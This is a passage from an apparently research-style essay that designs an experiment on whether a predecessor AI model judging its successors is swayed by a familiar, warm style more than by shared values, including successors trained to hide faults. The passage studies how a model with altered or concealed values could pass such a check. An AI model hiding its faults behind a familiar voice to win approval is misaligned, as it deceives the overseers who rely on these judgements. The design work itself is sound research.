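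The unrelated model's verdicts show how much of the style effect is specific to the predecessor. By the same arithmetic, values shift the unrelated model's verdicts by 57.5 points and style shifts them by 7.5. The predecessor's style effect is 25 points larger, which would be evidence that familiarity matters beyond a general liking for warm replies. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the unrelated model might be a better judge. The researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with a curt predecessor, which should favour the curt successors if familiarity is the cause.

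With 100 independent verdicts in each row, the estimate of 32.5 points would have a margin of error of about 8 points. But 100 verdicts on one trained model are not independent evidence about successors in general, since that model may have its own quirks, so the researchers would need to train several models for each combination.

No one appears to have published an experiment of this kind, although most of the parts for one exist. Awuni et al. had judges from every family assess answers from every family, but did not vary the models' values. Zhou et al. and Ji et al. varied style separately from content, but only in individual texts. The AuditBench models could serve as some of the successors whose values have been changed.

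If researchers building the models repeatedly found that training a successor to be curt made it less honest, or that training one to hide faults changed its voice, that would support the view that style and values move together. If all four combinations were easy to produce, a familiar voice would be weaker evidence of shared values. The experiment still couldn't show how common each combination is among real successors, because the researchers would decide how many of each to build.
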